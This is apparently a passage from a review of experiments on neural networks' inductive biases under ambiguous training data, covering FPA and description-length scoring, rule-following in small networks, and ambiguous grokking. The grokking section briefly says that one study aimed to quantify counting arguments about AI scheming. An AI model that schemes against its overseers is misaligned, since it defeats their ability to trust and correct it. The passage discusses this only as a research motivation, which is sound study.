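In the counting task, a single training example was enough to produce nearly the same behaviour in every run of an architecture, as measured by FPA, but the behaviour depended on the architecture. After one example with 40 a's, all 100 runs of the LSTM without attention counted perfectly, as did 99 of the 100 runs with attention. Transformers memorised in at least 97% of runs and CNNs in more than 90%, at every length tested. Later work is consistent with this contrast. *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively* (2024) reports that traditional recurrent networks, the family that includes LSTMs, easily learn to count beyond the range of their training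 data, while transformers need signals that mark each symbol's position to do so.

The length of the example mattered as well. With ten a's, no run of either LSTM counted perfectly. The add-or-multiply task shows a more complicated change, given here for the LSTM without attention:

| Length of training string | FPA, add | FPA, multiply | FPA, memorise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
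| 10 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 15 | 0.07 | 0.65 | 0.00 |
| 20 | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.00 |

An experimenter would have reported a strong bias toward addition after trying only the string of ten, or toward multiplication after trying only the string of 20. The LSTM with attention memorised in 97% of runs at length 5 and multiplied in 98% at length 20. At length 10, 40% of its runs added, 28% multiplied and 18% memorised.

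Kharitonov and Chaabouni suggest that the LSTMs avoid adding large numbers by switching to multiplication. They base this on an extra experiment in which the training output was three times as long as the input. If l is the length of the training input and m is the length of a new input, that example fits an output length of 3m, but also 2l + m and l + 2m. As the training string grew, the LSTM without attention shifted toward rules with larger multiples of m. At length 5, 49% of runs followed 2l + m. At length 10, 92% followed l + 2m, and at length 20, 78% followed 3m.

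In the hierarchical task, all the CNN runs followed the linear rule, while 69% of the transformer runs, 30% of the LSTM runs with attention and 5% of the LSTM runs without attention followed the hierarchical rule. No transformer or LSTM run followed the linear rule perfectly.

The candidate rules leave many runs unexplained. At length 5 in the table above, 96 of the 100 runs matched none of the three candidates. In eight of the twelve settings of the composition task, including every setting with an LSTM, the main results give an FPA of 0.00 for both rules. (The number may be nine, because the main results put the FPA for memorisation at 0.82 for the transformer with M = 36, while the appendix puts it at 0.00.) The candidate rules cover nearly all of what transformers and CNNs did in the arithmetic tasks, but much less of what happened elsewhere.

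An FPA of zero may mean that the runs follow some other rule, or that they follow a listed rule imperfectly. FPA counts one mistake the same as complete disagreement, which makes it very strict on long tests. If a network gives a rule's answer 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will match the rule on all 20 inputs of a 20-input test only about 54% of the time. On a test with thousands of inputs, almost every network would score zero.

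### Description length, step by step

A score based on probabilities can give partial credit. Kharitonov and Chaabouni use *description length*, which treats a learner's predictions as a way of compressing a rule's answers. They took the procedure from earlier work on data compression. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) explains it with two people, Alice and Bob. Both have a list of inputs, but only Alice has the correct answers, and she wants to send them to Bob in as short a message as possible.

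If both have the same trained network, Alice can use its predictions to encode the answers. Claude Shannon's theory of information shows that an answer with probability p can be sent in a message of length about −log p. With base-2 logarithms, the length is in bits, so an answer with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits. Kharitonov and Chaabouni use natural logarithms, which give the length in *nats*. One nat is about 1.44 bits. The message is almost zero length for an answer the network confidently expects and long for a surprising one.

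Bob doesn't have Alice's trained network. Alice could send him its weights, but this would be extremely wasteful. Blier and Ollivier consider a network with a million 32-bit weights and 50,000 pictures in ten classes. Sending the weights would take 32 million bits, about 200 times as many as sending the class of every picture without using a network.

The solution is for both people to train the same network as the message arrives. They agree beforehand on the starting weights, the seed and the training method, so their networks stay identical. Statisticians call this an online or *prequential* code, from "predictive" and "sequential". To measure a learner's preference for a candidate rule C, Kharitonov and Chaabouni apply it as follows:

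1. Alice sends the answers in the ambiguous training set, and both copies of the network train on them. This costs the same for every candidate rule, so the experimenters leave it out of the total.
2. Alice takes a test input and sends the answer that C gives. If the network gives that answer probability p, the cost is −ln p.
3. Both people add the input and C's answer to their training sets, and train the network again from its original starting weights.
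4. They repeat the second and third steps until they have covered all the test inputs, and then add up the costs.

In symbols, the description length is

L(C) = −Σ ln pₜ₋₁(C(xₜ) | xₜ),

where xₜ is the test input at step t and pₜ₋₁ is the network's prediction after it has trained on everything sent before that step. The experimenters compute L separately for each candidate rule and average it over the seeds. A lower L indicates a stronger preference. (Alice and Bob are only a way of explaining the sum, and nobody has to send a message.)

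Suppose the network assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95, in turn, to C's answers on three test inputs. The negative log probabilities are 0.69, 0.22 and 0.05 nats, so their sum, L, is about 0.97. If a rival rule's answers get probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, its L is about 3.10, so C fits the network's inductive bias better.

This explains how description length can register a preference that FPA scores as zero. A run that matches a rule on 19 of 20 inputs adds nothing to the FPA, but it can still give the rule's answers high probabilities and so a low cost. Even an answer that the network never produces affects the total, because a probability of 0.3 costs less than one of 0.003. The following results show both scores, with the figures for the two rules in the same order:

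| Learner and setting | Rules | FPA | L, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM without attention, 40 a's | count, memorise | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.01, 97.51 |
| LSTM without attention, 10 a's | count, memorise | 0.00, 0.00 | 88.27, 48.67 |
| CNN | hierarchical, linear | 0.00, 1.00 | 202.64, 0.00 |
| Transformer | hierarchical, linear | 0.69, 0.00 | 4.84, 35.04 |
| LSTM without attention | hierarchical, linear | 0.05, 0.00 | 31.04, 61.84 |
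| LSTM with attention, M = 36 | compose, memorise | 0.00, 0.00 | 62.34, 70.92 |

(The paper's discussion gives the transformer's hierarchical cost as 1.21 nats, exactly a quarter of the 4.84 in its main results. The preference is the same either way.)

When the FPA is high, both scores favour the same rule. Description length adds the most information when the FPA is zero or close to it. For example, after training on an example of ten a's, the LSTM without attention did not count or memorise perfectly in any run, but its description lengths clearly favoured memorisation.

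In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) found that description length has a similar advantage over accuracy. They trained small classifiers on the internal representations of a language model called ELMo. One task was to predict each word's part of speech, and the other was to predict a tag chosen at random for each word. On ELMo's lowest layer, the classifiers were more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the random tags took 302,000 bits to send and the real ones took 173,000. The classifiers needed fewer examples to find the pattern in the real tags, which accuracy after training doesn't show.

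### What a low cost can mean

Retraining makes description length harder to interpret. If Alice sent all the test answers at once, L would measure only how well the network predicts C after training on the ambiguous examples. When she sends them in smaller batches, the network also learns from the answers already sent. Kharitonov and Chaabouni acknowledge that L therefore combines how close the network already is to the rule with how quickly it can learn the rule from further examples.

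Networks that behave differently can have the same total. Suppose there are 20 test inputs. One network gives each of C's answers a probability of 0.7, for a total of 7.1 nats. Another gives C's first answer a probability of 0.001 but, after training on that answer, gives each of the other 19 a probability of 0.99. Its total is also 7.1 nats. After training on the ambiguous set alone, the first network would probably follow C on the test inputs, and the second might not follow it at all.

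A sudden improvement of this kind is quite plausible. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, use a simple model to show that one example can rule out all but one hypothesis, however many there were at the start. In an ambiguous-training experiment, the first test answer can do the same to a short list of candidate rules. A learner that considered only the two listed rules would know which was right as soon as it saw the answer for an input on which they disagree.

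Kharitonov and Chaabouni also measured the speed of learning separately. In a composition task with 1,000 symbols, they gradually increased the number that appeared with "thrice" in training and measured the average loss on the remaining tripled answers at each stage. For CNNs, this loss was almost zero after only 20 "thrice" examples. LSTMs without attention started with a higher loss than transformers, but theirs was lower after 120 examples and almost zero after 600. The transformers' loss fell only slightly. Whether LSTMs without attention or transformers are more inclined to compose therefore depends on how many examples of composition they have already seen.

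The distinction matters for one of the paper's claims about SCAN, a standard test of composition in which a network translates commands into sequences of actions. In one version, the word "jump" appears only on its own in training, and the test consists of 7,706 commands that combine it with other words. LSTMs and transformers get almost none of these commands right, but they don't produce the memorised answer, a single jump, either. However, the transformer's description length was 7,300 nats under the compositional rule, compared with 23,700 under memorisation. Kharitonov and Chaabouni conclude that a bias towards memorisation does not explain the networks' failure.

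But in this experiment they sent the answers in batches of 1,024, so for every batch after the first, the network had already trained on at least 1,024 commands that combined "jump" with other words. The low total may mainly show that the networks learn to compose "jump" after seeing examples, rather than that they were inclined to compose it beforehand. The code length of the first batch alone would be better evidence about that inclination.

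Kharitonov and Chaabouni also say that description length takes a network's complexity into account when comparing learners. It does so only indirectly. As Donoway and colleagues point out, Alice never sends the network, so its size adds no bits by itself. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) makes the same point, noting that every bit of the code encodes an answer. The paper then proves that the extra bits used because the network is still learning set an upper limit on the description length of its trained weights, if that length is measured relative to the weights the training method tends to produce. In practice, a large network's size lengthens the code only if the network learns slowly.

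The score also depends on the training method, and Donoway and colleagues recommend either holding the method fixed or varying it deliberately. A single run can also distort an average score. With 40 a's, the LSTM with attention averaged 7.84 nats for counting, compared with 0.01 for the LSTM without attention, and Kharitonov and Chaabouni take this as a sign that the LSTM without attention has a stronger bias. But one run in 100 with a score of 784 nats would produce an average of 7.84 even if the other 99 scored zero. Exactly one run with attention failed to count perfectly, so the difference between the averages may come largely from that run.

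### Preferring a rule and adopting it

Description length usually serves to compare candidates, and a comparison can have a winner that the learner doesn't follow. Suppose that a learner gives C₁'s answer to a test question a probability of 0.01, gives C₂'s answer 0.001, and gives some unlisted answer 0.9. The costs are as follows:

| Answer | Probability | Cost in nats |
|---|---|---|
| C₁ | 0.01 | 4.61 |
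| C₂ | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| Unlisted | 0.9 | 0.11 |

C₁ scores 2.30 nats higher than C₂ because the learner assigns C₁'s answer ten times the probability of C₂'s. But the learner will nearly always give the unlisted answer, so although it *prefers* C₁ to C₂, it has *adopted* neither rule.

Running more seeds wouldn't reveal that the learner follows neither rule. If every seed gave similar probabilities, adding seeds would just make the difference between C₁ and C₂ more statistically significant. A significance test shows only that one of these values is reliably lower than the other.

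Blier and Ollivier use an absolute standard, comparing each description length with that of guessing evenly among all the possible answers. An even guess among K answers takes ln K nats each time, or 2.30 nats for ten answers, so both C₁ and C₂ do worse than guessing. This strongly suggests that the list of candidates is missing whatever the learner does.

The same check can be applied to a real result. In the last row of the earlier table, the LSTM with attention needed 62.34 nats to encode the compositional answers and 70.92 to encode the memorised ones, a statistically significant difference. Only four test answers remained to be encoded. Under the compositional rule, each consists of three symbols and an end marker. Guessing evenly among the 40 symbols and the end marker takes ln 41, or about 3.71 nats, at each of the 16 steps, for a total of 59.4 nats. The memorised answers have only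 eight steps, so guessing them takes 29.7 nats. Even if the reported figures cover all four answers together, the network did worse than random guessing on both rules. It preferred composition in the sense that it needed fewer nats to encode those answers, but there is no sign that it had adopted the compositional rule.

The calculation also shows that a longer answer usually gets a higher, and therefore worse, score, whatever the learner prefers. Under an even guess, the tripled answers score twice as high as the memorised ones. It would be fairer to compare each rule's score with its own baseline as well as with the other rule's score. For this network, composition still does better, at 2.9 nats above its baseline compared with 41.2 for memorisation.

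FPA avoids this mistake, since a rule can't get a high FPA unless most runs follow it on the test. But an FPA of zero doesn't show what the runs are doing instead, and they may be following an unlisted rule quite consistently. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) report an example in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* They trained 270 transformers to classify strings of brackets, using 18 combinations of settings with 15 runs each. The training strings fitted two rules. One accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other also requires the brackets to be properly nested, as in "(())".

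Li and colleagues separated the rules with 1,000 new strings that had equal numbers of each bracket in an improper order, so the equal-number rule accepts them all and the nesting rule rejects them all. They plotted the answers of all the networks together and found a group near each rule and a small third group. Networks in the third group accepted the new strings that began with an opening bracket and rejected the rest. They did not use this shortcut on strings like those in training, where it would have misclassified half of the unacceptable ones. If the researchers had scored the answers against only the two listed rules, they would have counted these networks as following neither.

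A low description length can nevertheless predict which rule a network will adopt, if it is calculated for that purpose. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. The images also had colours and small watermarks that were associated with the correct answer. For each of these features, the researchers estimated the cost of learning to use it and the cost per example of the uncertainty that remained afterwards. The total cost of relying on a feature with N training examples is then

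cost of learning the feature + N × cost per example.

Suppose colour takes 100 bits to learn plus 0.5 bits per example, while shape takes 1,000 bits plus 0.2 per example. Colour needs fewer bits in total until there are 3,000 examples, after which shape needs fewer. Marty and colleagues calculated such switching points for a range of conditions and found a correlation of 0.976 with the amounts of data at which trained networks actually changed from one feature to the other.

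This is good evidence that description length measures something important about which solution a network learns, but the conditions were favourable. Marty and colleagues had built the images themselves, so they knew which features to consider. Their candidate solutions each used separate features, while real networks moved gradually from one solution to another and could use a mixture. If a training set is fully ambiguous, every rule that fits it perfectly adds the same description length per example. The formula then predicts that the network will use the rule that takes the fewest bits to learn, and that more data of the same kind will not change this.

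### How far the results depend on the settings

Kharitonov and Chaabouni repeated their experiments with networks of different sizes and numbers of layers, using 20 seeds for each setting. They report that only 3 of the 136 settings reversed a preference. An LSTM without attention changed from multiplication to addition when its hidden layer was smaller, and an LSTM with attention made the same change when it had three layers instead of one. A transformer changed from memorisation to composition when it had a larger *embedding*, the list of numbers that represents each symbol inside the network.

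A version of the transformer closer in design to a language model had the same inductive biases as the standard one. All 20 of its runs memorised in the two arithmetic tasks, and all 20 followed the hierarchical rule in the hierarchical task.

The figure of 3 in 136 overstates how stable the results are, because it counts only changes in which rule came out ahead. Many preferences became much weaker or stronger without reversing. With one layer, every run of the LSTM without attention counted perfectly after an example of 40 a's. With ten layers, only 6% did, and 47% memorised. In the composition task, LSTMs scored zero for both rules with an embedding of 16 numbers and M = 36. With an embedding of 64 numbers, 95% of their runs composed perfectly. An experimenter who used only the smaller embedding and looked only at FPA would have no evidence that LSTMs could solve the task.

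The 136 settings also left out the changes that affected the LSTMs most. These included the length of the training string, which could change the preferred rule from addition to multiplication, and dropout. When Kharitonov and Chaabouni removed dropout, the LSTM without attention preferred memorisation to counting (16.52 nats against 56.23), and neither LSTM had a significant preference in the hierarchical task. They suggest that a difference in dropout explains why McCoy and colleagues reached a different conclusion about LSTMs. CNNs and transformers kept their preferences without dropout, although some became much weaker. Only 5% of transformer runs followed the hierarchical rule perfectly without dropout, compared with 69% in the main experiment and 100% with a dropout probability of 0.2.

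## What changed when more rules were considered

Kharitonov and Chaabouni interpreted the transformers' answers in the hierarchical-or-linear task as a preference for hierarchical structure, but their test could not show whether they were picking the middle symbol or the rarest one. Wilson and Frank repeated the experiment in *Inductive Bias Is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2023), using strings for which the two explanations predict different answers.

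They added a third candidate, which they call the counting rule: output the symbol that occurs least often, but at least once. (It has nothing to do with the rule of the same name in the count-or-memorise task.)

Description length could not have exposed the problem, because it depends only on a model's answers and not on the method behind them. The hierarchical and counting rules give identical answers on the original test strings, so the transformers' description length is 4.84 nats for both rules.

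### Which inputs separate the rules

Two short strings are enough to tell the three rules apart:

| Rule | *abaaa* | *aabaa* |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical: the middle symbol | a | b |
| Linear: the fifth symbol | a | a |
| Counting: the rarest symbol | b | b |

Each rule gives a different pair of answers. None gives the remaining pair, b followed by a, so a network that gave it would show that the list of rules is incomplete.

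No single string can separate all three rules, because there are only two possible outputs and at least two of the rules must share one. In general, t test inputs allow 2^t patterns of answers, and separating k rules requires k different patterns, so t must be at least log₂ k. Three rules therefore require at least two inputs, and five to eight rules require at least three. Two inputs can also separate four rules, but then every pattern matches a listed rule, so no pattern can reveal an unlisted one. Using more inputs than the minimum is worthwhile for this reason. Ten inputs allow 1,024 patterns, and three rules account for only three of them.

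The inputs also have to divide the rules in different ways. The strings *aabaa* and *bbbabbb* both distinguish the linear rule from the other two, but adding more strings of this kind would not distinguish the hierarchical rule from counting. Wilson and Frank therefore let the odd symbol appear in any position, as in *abbbb* and *babbb*.

The follow-up experiment included 100 training runs of each type of network, with the same settings as the original. Of the transformer runs, 79% followed the counting rule on every test string and none followed the hierarchical rule. The transformers may have learned the counting rule more often because attention can average over all positions in a string, which directly gives the share of each symbol.

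The CNNs still preferred the linear rule, and 84% of their runs followed it perfectly. No LSTM run matched any of the three rules. But on strings where the middle and fifth symbols differ, the median LSTM gave the middle symbol 87.5% of the time without attention and 75% with it. If these strings have odd lengths, a network that always picked the rarest symbol would give the middle symbol 50% of the time, because the rarest symbol is in the middle in half of them and in fifth place in the rest. So the LSTMs seem to favour the middle symbol over the fifth, and counting alone doesn't explain this.

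The longer list is still incomplete. Another rule that fits the training set is to output b if the number of b's is odd and a otherwise, since the four strings contain zero, one, nine and eight b's. This parity rule gives the same answer as counting on any odd-length string in which one symbol differs from the rest. The two rules differ on even-length strings such as *bbab*, where parity gives b and counting gives a. Wilson and Frank's formula for their test strings appears to include even lengths. If the test did include them, the transformers that matched counting perfectly were not following parity.

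### Attempts to produce a preference for structure

Large pretrained transformers are sensitive to sentence structure, so Wilson and Frank asked whether richer training data would lead small ones to prefer the middle symbol to the rarest. They wrote a small grammar that produces strings whose two halves mirror each other, and trained networks on 40 strings of 3 to 11 symbols. The linear rule no longer fitted the training data, because the middle symbol was not always the fifth. The hierarchical and counting rules still fitted, because the middle symbol was always the rarest or the only one in the string. In the test strings, the middle symbol was not the rarest. In *babab*, for instance, the middle symbol is b and the rarest is a.

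One version of the training set had equal numbers of strings of each length. In another, the grammar had a 50% chance of adding each further layer, so short strings were more common, as they are when a process can repeat inside itself. Wilson and Frank also tried each version with brackets that marked the layers, so that *babab* became [b[a[b]a]b]. The FPA was as follows:

| Training strings | Transformers, counting | CNNs, middle symbol |
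|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of each length | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| The same, with brackets | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Short strings more common | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| The same, with brackets | 0.18 | 0.55 |

No transformer run followed the middle-symbol rule perfectly, and no LSTM run followed either rule perfectly. In the last row, few transformer runs counted without a mistake, but the transformers' individual answers still favoured counting.

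The brackets had a large effect on the CNNs, but probably not because these networks had learned to represent the layers. One of the paper's reviewers pointed out that a network can find the middle symbol by looking for the one directly between an opening and a closing bracket. Wilson and Frank kept the original settings, in which each CNN filter covers three neighbouring symbols, exactly enough to detect this pattern.

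Making short strings more common shifted the LSTMs and CNNs from favouring the rarest symbol to favouring the middle one, although no run did so consistently. Wilson and Frank describe this as a hierarchical bias, but the parity rule makes the same predictions. In a mirrored string, every symbol outside the middle has a matching partner, so the number of b's is odd exactly when the middle symbol is b. A network could therefore give all the "hierarchical" answers by tracking whether the number of b's was odd or even, without using the string's structure.

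These results concern small networks that learned to turn a string into a single symbol. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) compares five training objectives on five datasets and finds that only language modelling consistently leads transformers to generalise hierarchically. So Wilson and Frank's transformers may have favoured counting partly because of how they were trained, and a transformer trained to predict text could well behave differently.

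### More ways to interpret "thrice"

Wilson and Frank also found a flaw in the composition task. Of the task's 40 symbols, M appear with "thrice" in training. The original test used only the remaining symbols, so it shrank as M grew, from 34 symbols when M was 6 to 16 when M was 24 and 4 when M was 36.

Suppose a network has a 90% chance of tripling each new symbol correctly, independently of the others. It would triple them all correctly about 3% of the time with 34 symbols, 19% with 16, and 66% with 4. FPA would therefore rise with M even if the network's tendency to compose stayed the same.

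To remove this effect, Wilson and Frank used 100 symbols and always tested those numbered 50 to 100, which never appeared with "thrice" in training. Perfect agreement became rare, with only 3 of the 1,200 runs following any one pattern throughout. Only one of those 3, a CNN, tripled the correct output.

This is weaker evidence of inconsistency than it seems. In the original experiment, 75% of CNN runs composed perfectly on the 4 test symbols when M was 36. If the answers were independent, that implies about 93% accuracy per symbol, and networks with that accuracy would be perfect on 51 symbols only about 3% of the time. The training set also changed, because "thrice" now appeared with at most 36 of 100 symbols instead of 36 of 40. The new design compares values of M fairly, but its FPA figures are not directly comparable with those from 2021.

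The individual answers are more informative. Wilson and Frank labelled the correct output of the tested symbol A and other outputs B, C and D. They sorted all answers of up to three symbols into 22 patterns. The original candidate rules covered only two of these, AAA (the compositional answer) and A (the memorised answer), leaving 20 uncovered.

When M was 6, the LSTMs' most common answer was BBB, which repeats a wrong symbol three times. ABB became more common as M grew, and when M was 36, the LSTMs with attention gave ABB and BBB about equally often. The CNNs gave a wide range of answers when M was 6, but AAA was their most common answer for larger values of M. The transformers favoured A and B about equally when M was 6, and gave BBB about as often as A when M was 24 or 36.

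In answers of two or three symbols, on average at least 97.6% of the wrong symbols had appeared with "thrice" in training. A network that answers BBB may therefore have learned to produce a triple after "thrice" and defaulted to a familiar one.

Wilson and Frank argue that AAA is not the only compositional answer. They also count any answer that contains A along with at least two other symbols. Their example is BBA, which would make sense if "thrice" meant "produce two B's and then the symbol's own output". That meaning would be consistent if B were always the same symbol, but the scoring allowed B to vary between answers, and the networks showed no tendency to reuse the same one. Most of the ABB answers therefore look more like failed attempts at AAA than a different interpretation of "thrice".

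The paper reports that many answers fell outside the two original rules and shows their distribution, but it doesn't give a total. For the transformers with an M of 6, the share was at least 29.2%, because that many of their answers were longer than three symbols and so matched neither the original rules nor any of the other 20 patterns. Most of these long answers ran to the limit of 200 symbols, which suggests that the networks often failed to stop.

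Wilson and Frank used SCAN, the test in which networks translate commands into actions, to see whether more varied training would help. When "jump" appeared only on its own in training, the CNNs got a few of the combined commands right and the other networks got none. In another version, the training set included "jump" combined with other words, but never with "twice" or "thrice" applied to it. All four types of network then got most of the "twice" and "thrice" commands right.

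The networks did worse on the simple command "jump twice" than on longer ones such as "jump opposite right twice". Wilson and Frank tentatively suggest that this is because "jump" and "twice" never appeared next to each other in training, while every pair of adjacent words in the longer command did. If this is correct, a network may fail a test of composition because of an unfamiliar word pair, even if it can combine the words in other contexts.

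### Which of the 2021 conclusions survive

The conclusions that CNNs prefer the linear rule and that they compose more as they see more examples of composition still hold. Wilson and Frank did not repeat the two arithmetic tasks, so those results are unchanged.

Transformers preferred the middle symbol to the fifth on the original test strings, but a rule that picks the rarest symbol explains this better than the hierarchical rule does. The conclusion that transformers prefer the hierarchical rule therefore no longer holds.

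Several other conclusions hold only as comparisons between two rules. LSTMs still favour the middle symbol over the fifth, but they don't follow the middle-symbol rule consistently. Transformers and LSTMs still give the memorised answer more often than the compositional one, but both often give answers that fit neither. Kharitonov and Chaabouni's statement that their candidate rules cover much of the networks' behaviour is therefore wrong for LSTMs and transformers in the composition task.

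Transformers and LSTMs had both seemed to prefer hierarchical rules, although nobody had built that preference into them. Kharitonov and Chaabouni took this as support for the theory that human biases can arise from low-level constraints in the brain, with no explicit encoding of linguistic structure. The theory may still be right, but the transformers, which were the clearest example in these experiments, no longer support it.

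### Networks that learn neither rule

Wilson and Frank could explain most of the transformer runs in the hierarchical task by adding one rule. Experiments on *ambiguous grokking* produced many networks that are harder to explain. In *grokking*, a network first memorises its training set and only much later starts to get new examples right.

Researchers often study grokking with mathematical *groups*. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them to get an element of the set, subject to a few conditions. Its multiplication table lists all the results. A common example is S₅, whose elements are the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, so its table has 14,400 entries. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) describes the usual task, in which a network trains on a random 40% of the entries and has to predict the other 8,640. Every element appears in training, so the network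 can succeed only by learning how elements combine.

In the ambiguous version, the researchers chose two groups of the same size and trained networks only on the entries where the two tables agree. A smaller example shows how such pairs work. Let each element consist of a number, which can be 0, 1 or 2, and a switch, which can be on or off. Consider two ways of combining a pair of elements:

- **Always add.** Add the numbers, starting again from 0 after 2. The new switch is on if exactly one of the old switches was on.
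- **Sometimes subtract.** Do the same, but subtract the second number if the first element's switch is on.

Combining (1, on) with (1, off) gives (2, on) by the first method and (0, on) by the second. The methods agree whenever the first switch is off or the second number is 0, which is true of 24 of the 36 possible pairs. A network trained on those 24 pairs has no evidence about which method to use for the other 12.

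The main experiments used larger groups with the same construction. S₅ and a group called A₅ × Z₂ both have 120 elements, and their tables agree on 7,920 entries, or 55%. The researchers trained 100 networks on all of these entries, and later trained 10,000 smaller networks on a pair of groups with 24 elements each:

| Groups | Networks | Learned the first | Learned the second | Learned neither |
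|---|---|---|---|---|
| S₅ and A₅ × Z₂ | 100 | about 4% | about 6% | about 90% |
| S₄ and A₄ × Z₂ | 10,000 | 6.5% | 0.5% | 93% |

The difference between 4 and 6 networks is too small to show a preference, as the researchers said. In the larger experiment, networks learned S₄ 13 times as often as A₄ × Z₂, a clear preference among those that learned either group. But only 7% of the networks did, so reporting this ratio alone would have left out the behaviour of the other 93%.

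The results also varied with the choice of groups. For one pair with 75% agreement, the networks learned only the group in which the order of the elements makes no difference. For another pair with 51% agreement, no network learned either group. The researchers suspected that this was because some answers were much more common than others in the training set.

The remaining networks did generalise, although the researchers initially described them as having only memorised their training sets. Every network trained on a random 60% of the entries that S₅ and A₅ × Z₂ share went on to get all of the shared entries right. The open question is what these networks were doing on the entries where the groups disagree.

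The networks' outputs varied widely and were generally not simple mixtures of the two groups. Many networks were still changing their answers on these entries late in training, even though they had stopped making mistakes on the training set. Some might have settled on one of the groups with more training. Other networks had already stopped changing their answers.

The researchers looked for simple solutions by estimating each network's *local learning coefficient*, which measures how precisely its weights need to be set. A lower coefficient means that more settings of the weights work about equally well, so the solution is simpler in this sense. Networks that learned S₄ tended to have lower coefficients than those that learned A₄ × Z₂, which fits the idea that networks find the simpler rule more often.

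However, many networks with low coefficients had learned neither group. The researchers thought these networks might have found simple solutions unlike either group, but could not say what the solutions were. A low coefficient may be a reason to look for an unlisted rule, but it doesn't identify the rule.

They had hoped to relate the complexity of a solution to how often networks learn it, and so quantify the counting arguments about scheming. They did not fully succeed, because the coefficient was so closely correlated with the final training loss in their networks that they could not tell which of the two mattered.

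Another experiment shows that networks can partly lose a rule they have learned when further training uses only ambiguous examples. The researchers first trained networks on random entries from the S₅ table until they had learned the whole group, then continued training on only the entries that S₅ shares with A₅ × Z₂. About 7% of the networks partly lost S₅ while still getting every shared entry right, and a few of those later relearned it. The same thing happened to 8% of networks when the researchers swapped the groups. The shared entries were consistent with the group these networks had learned, but the networks could get them right without keeping it.

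### Later experiments with brackets

Li and colleagues found a similar problem in their experiment with brackets, where networks could check either for equal numbers of opening and closing brackets or for proper nesting. Of their 270 transformers, 66 followed the equal-number rule on every test string and only 3 followed the nesting rule on every test string. The other 201 (74%) followed neither rule perfectly, although 25 came within 10 percentage points of a perfect score on the nesting rule.

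The third group contained 18 networks that accepted any test string beginning with an opening bracket. About 55% of the test strings began with a closing bracket, so these networks rejected about that share. Judged by that average alone, they would have seemed to be guessing almost at random, even though they gave nearly identical answers.

All 18 networks had a single layer and were trained without *weight decay*, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small. With weight decay, every single-layer network learned the equal-number rule. Li and colleagues suggest that the 18 networks learned the first-bracket rule early in training, then learned to override it only on strings like those in the training set. Many other single-layer networks seemed to follow this rule temporarily during training, which supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.

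LSTMs behaved more consistently. Every LSTM that learned the training task rejected more than 60% of the test strings, which put it closer to the nesting rule than to the equal-number rule. This doesn't show that LSTMs represent the nested structure, because a network can also check for nesting by counting. It can add one for each opening bracket, subtract one for each closing bracket, and accept the string if the total never falls below zero and ends at zero. In Wilson and Frank's experiment, too, counting could produce answers that looked hierarchical.

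Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, used the same task to test whether different ambiguous examples would change the rule that networks learn. They trained 100 networks on the original data and 100 on each of two modified training sets, in which every example still fitted both rules. They then tested the networks on strings that satisfied the equal-number rule but not the nesting rule. Networks trained on the original data rejected an average of 31% of these strings. Most of these networks followed the equal-number rule, and some followed the nesting rule.

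One modified set contained extra strings that were properly nested except for two additional closing brackets at the end. Both rules reject these strings, but Wang and Murfet had estimated that adding them would raise the local learning coefficient of the nesting solution and barely change that of the equal-number solution. After training on this set, all 100 networks followed the equal-number rule, and the average rejection rate fell to 0.4%.

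The other set contained extra strings with almost equal numbers of brackets, and it raised the average to 49.7%. Wang and Murfet had predicted an increase, but for a different reason. They had expected these strings to make the equal-number solution more complex. Instead, the coefficients fell for both solutions, and much more for nesting.

An experimenter who used only one of these three training sets could therefore have reached quite different conclusions about the networks' bias depending on which one they chose, although all three were ambiguous between the same two rules. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) similarly argues that, for English grammar, the training data determine whether the hierarchical or the linear rule is simpler for a language model.

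## Tests on language rules, from small networks to pretrained models

Linguists have already proposed some candidate rules for English grammar, whereas an experimenter who builds an ambiguous set of bracket strings has to invent them. For example, the main-auxiliary and first-auxiliary rules for forming questions agree on simple sentences but differ when the subject contains a relative clause.

If a learner generally prefers rules based on sentence structure to rules based on word order, it should show that preference in other constructions as well as questions. An experimenter can test this by deriving a similar pair of rules for another construction and checking whether the same learner makes the same kind of choice.

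### Question formation in recurrent networks

In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) trained networks to copy a statement or turn it into a question, depending on a marker at the end of the input. As in their 2018 experiment, they withheld all questions whose subject contained a relative clause.

In early experiments, most networks rarely produced the exact question that either rule predicts. They cut sentences short or confused similar words, so both rules would have scored close to zero on whole questions. McCoy and colleagues therefore scored only the first word of each withheld question, which is enough to separate the rules if the two auxiliaries differ. In most designs, more than 98% of the first words were one of those two auxiliaries. The researchers also left out sentences with one singular and one plural auxiliary, because a network could choose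 between those by number alone. *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023), which studies networks trained on speech to children, reports both first-word and whole-question scores for much the same reason.

The table gives the median share of test questions that began with the main auxiliary, over 100 runs of each design. A simple recurrent network (SRN) updates one internal state after each word. Gated recurrent units (GRUs) and LSTMs add gates that control what the network keeps. Content-based attention uses the contents of the input positions to select among them, while location-based attention selects positions without using their contents.

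| Network | No attention | Location-based | Content-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRN | failed the training task | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| GRU | 0.01 | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| LSTM | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

For most of these networks, a low score means they moved the first auxiliary. The SRN with location-based attention is an exception. It began 43% of its answers with the main auxiliary and 45% with the first auxiliary, so about 12% fitted neither rule.

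The type of unit and the type of attention both changed the result, and they interacted, though neither has any obvious connection with grammar. SRNs were more likely to move the main auxiliary with content-based attention than with location-based attention, but GRUs were less likely to. Scores also varied widely between runs, from 0.17 to 0.90 for the SRNs with content-based attention.

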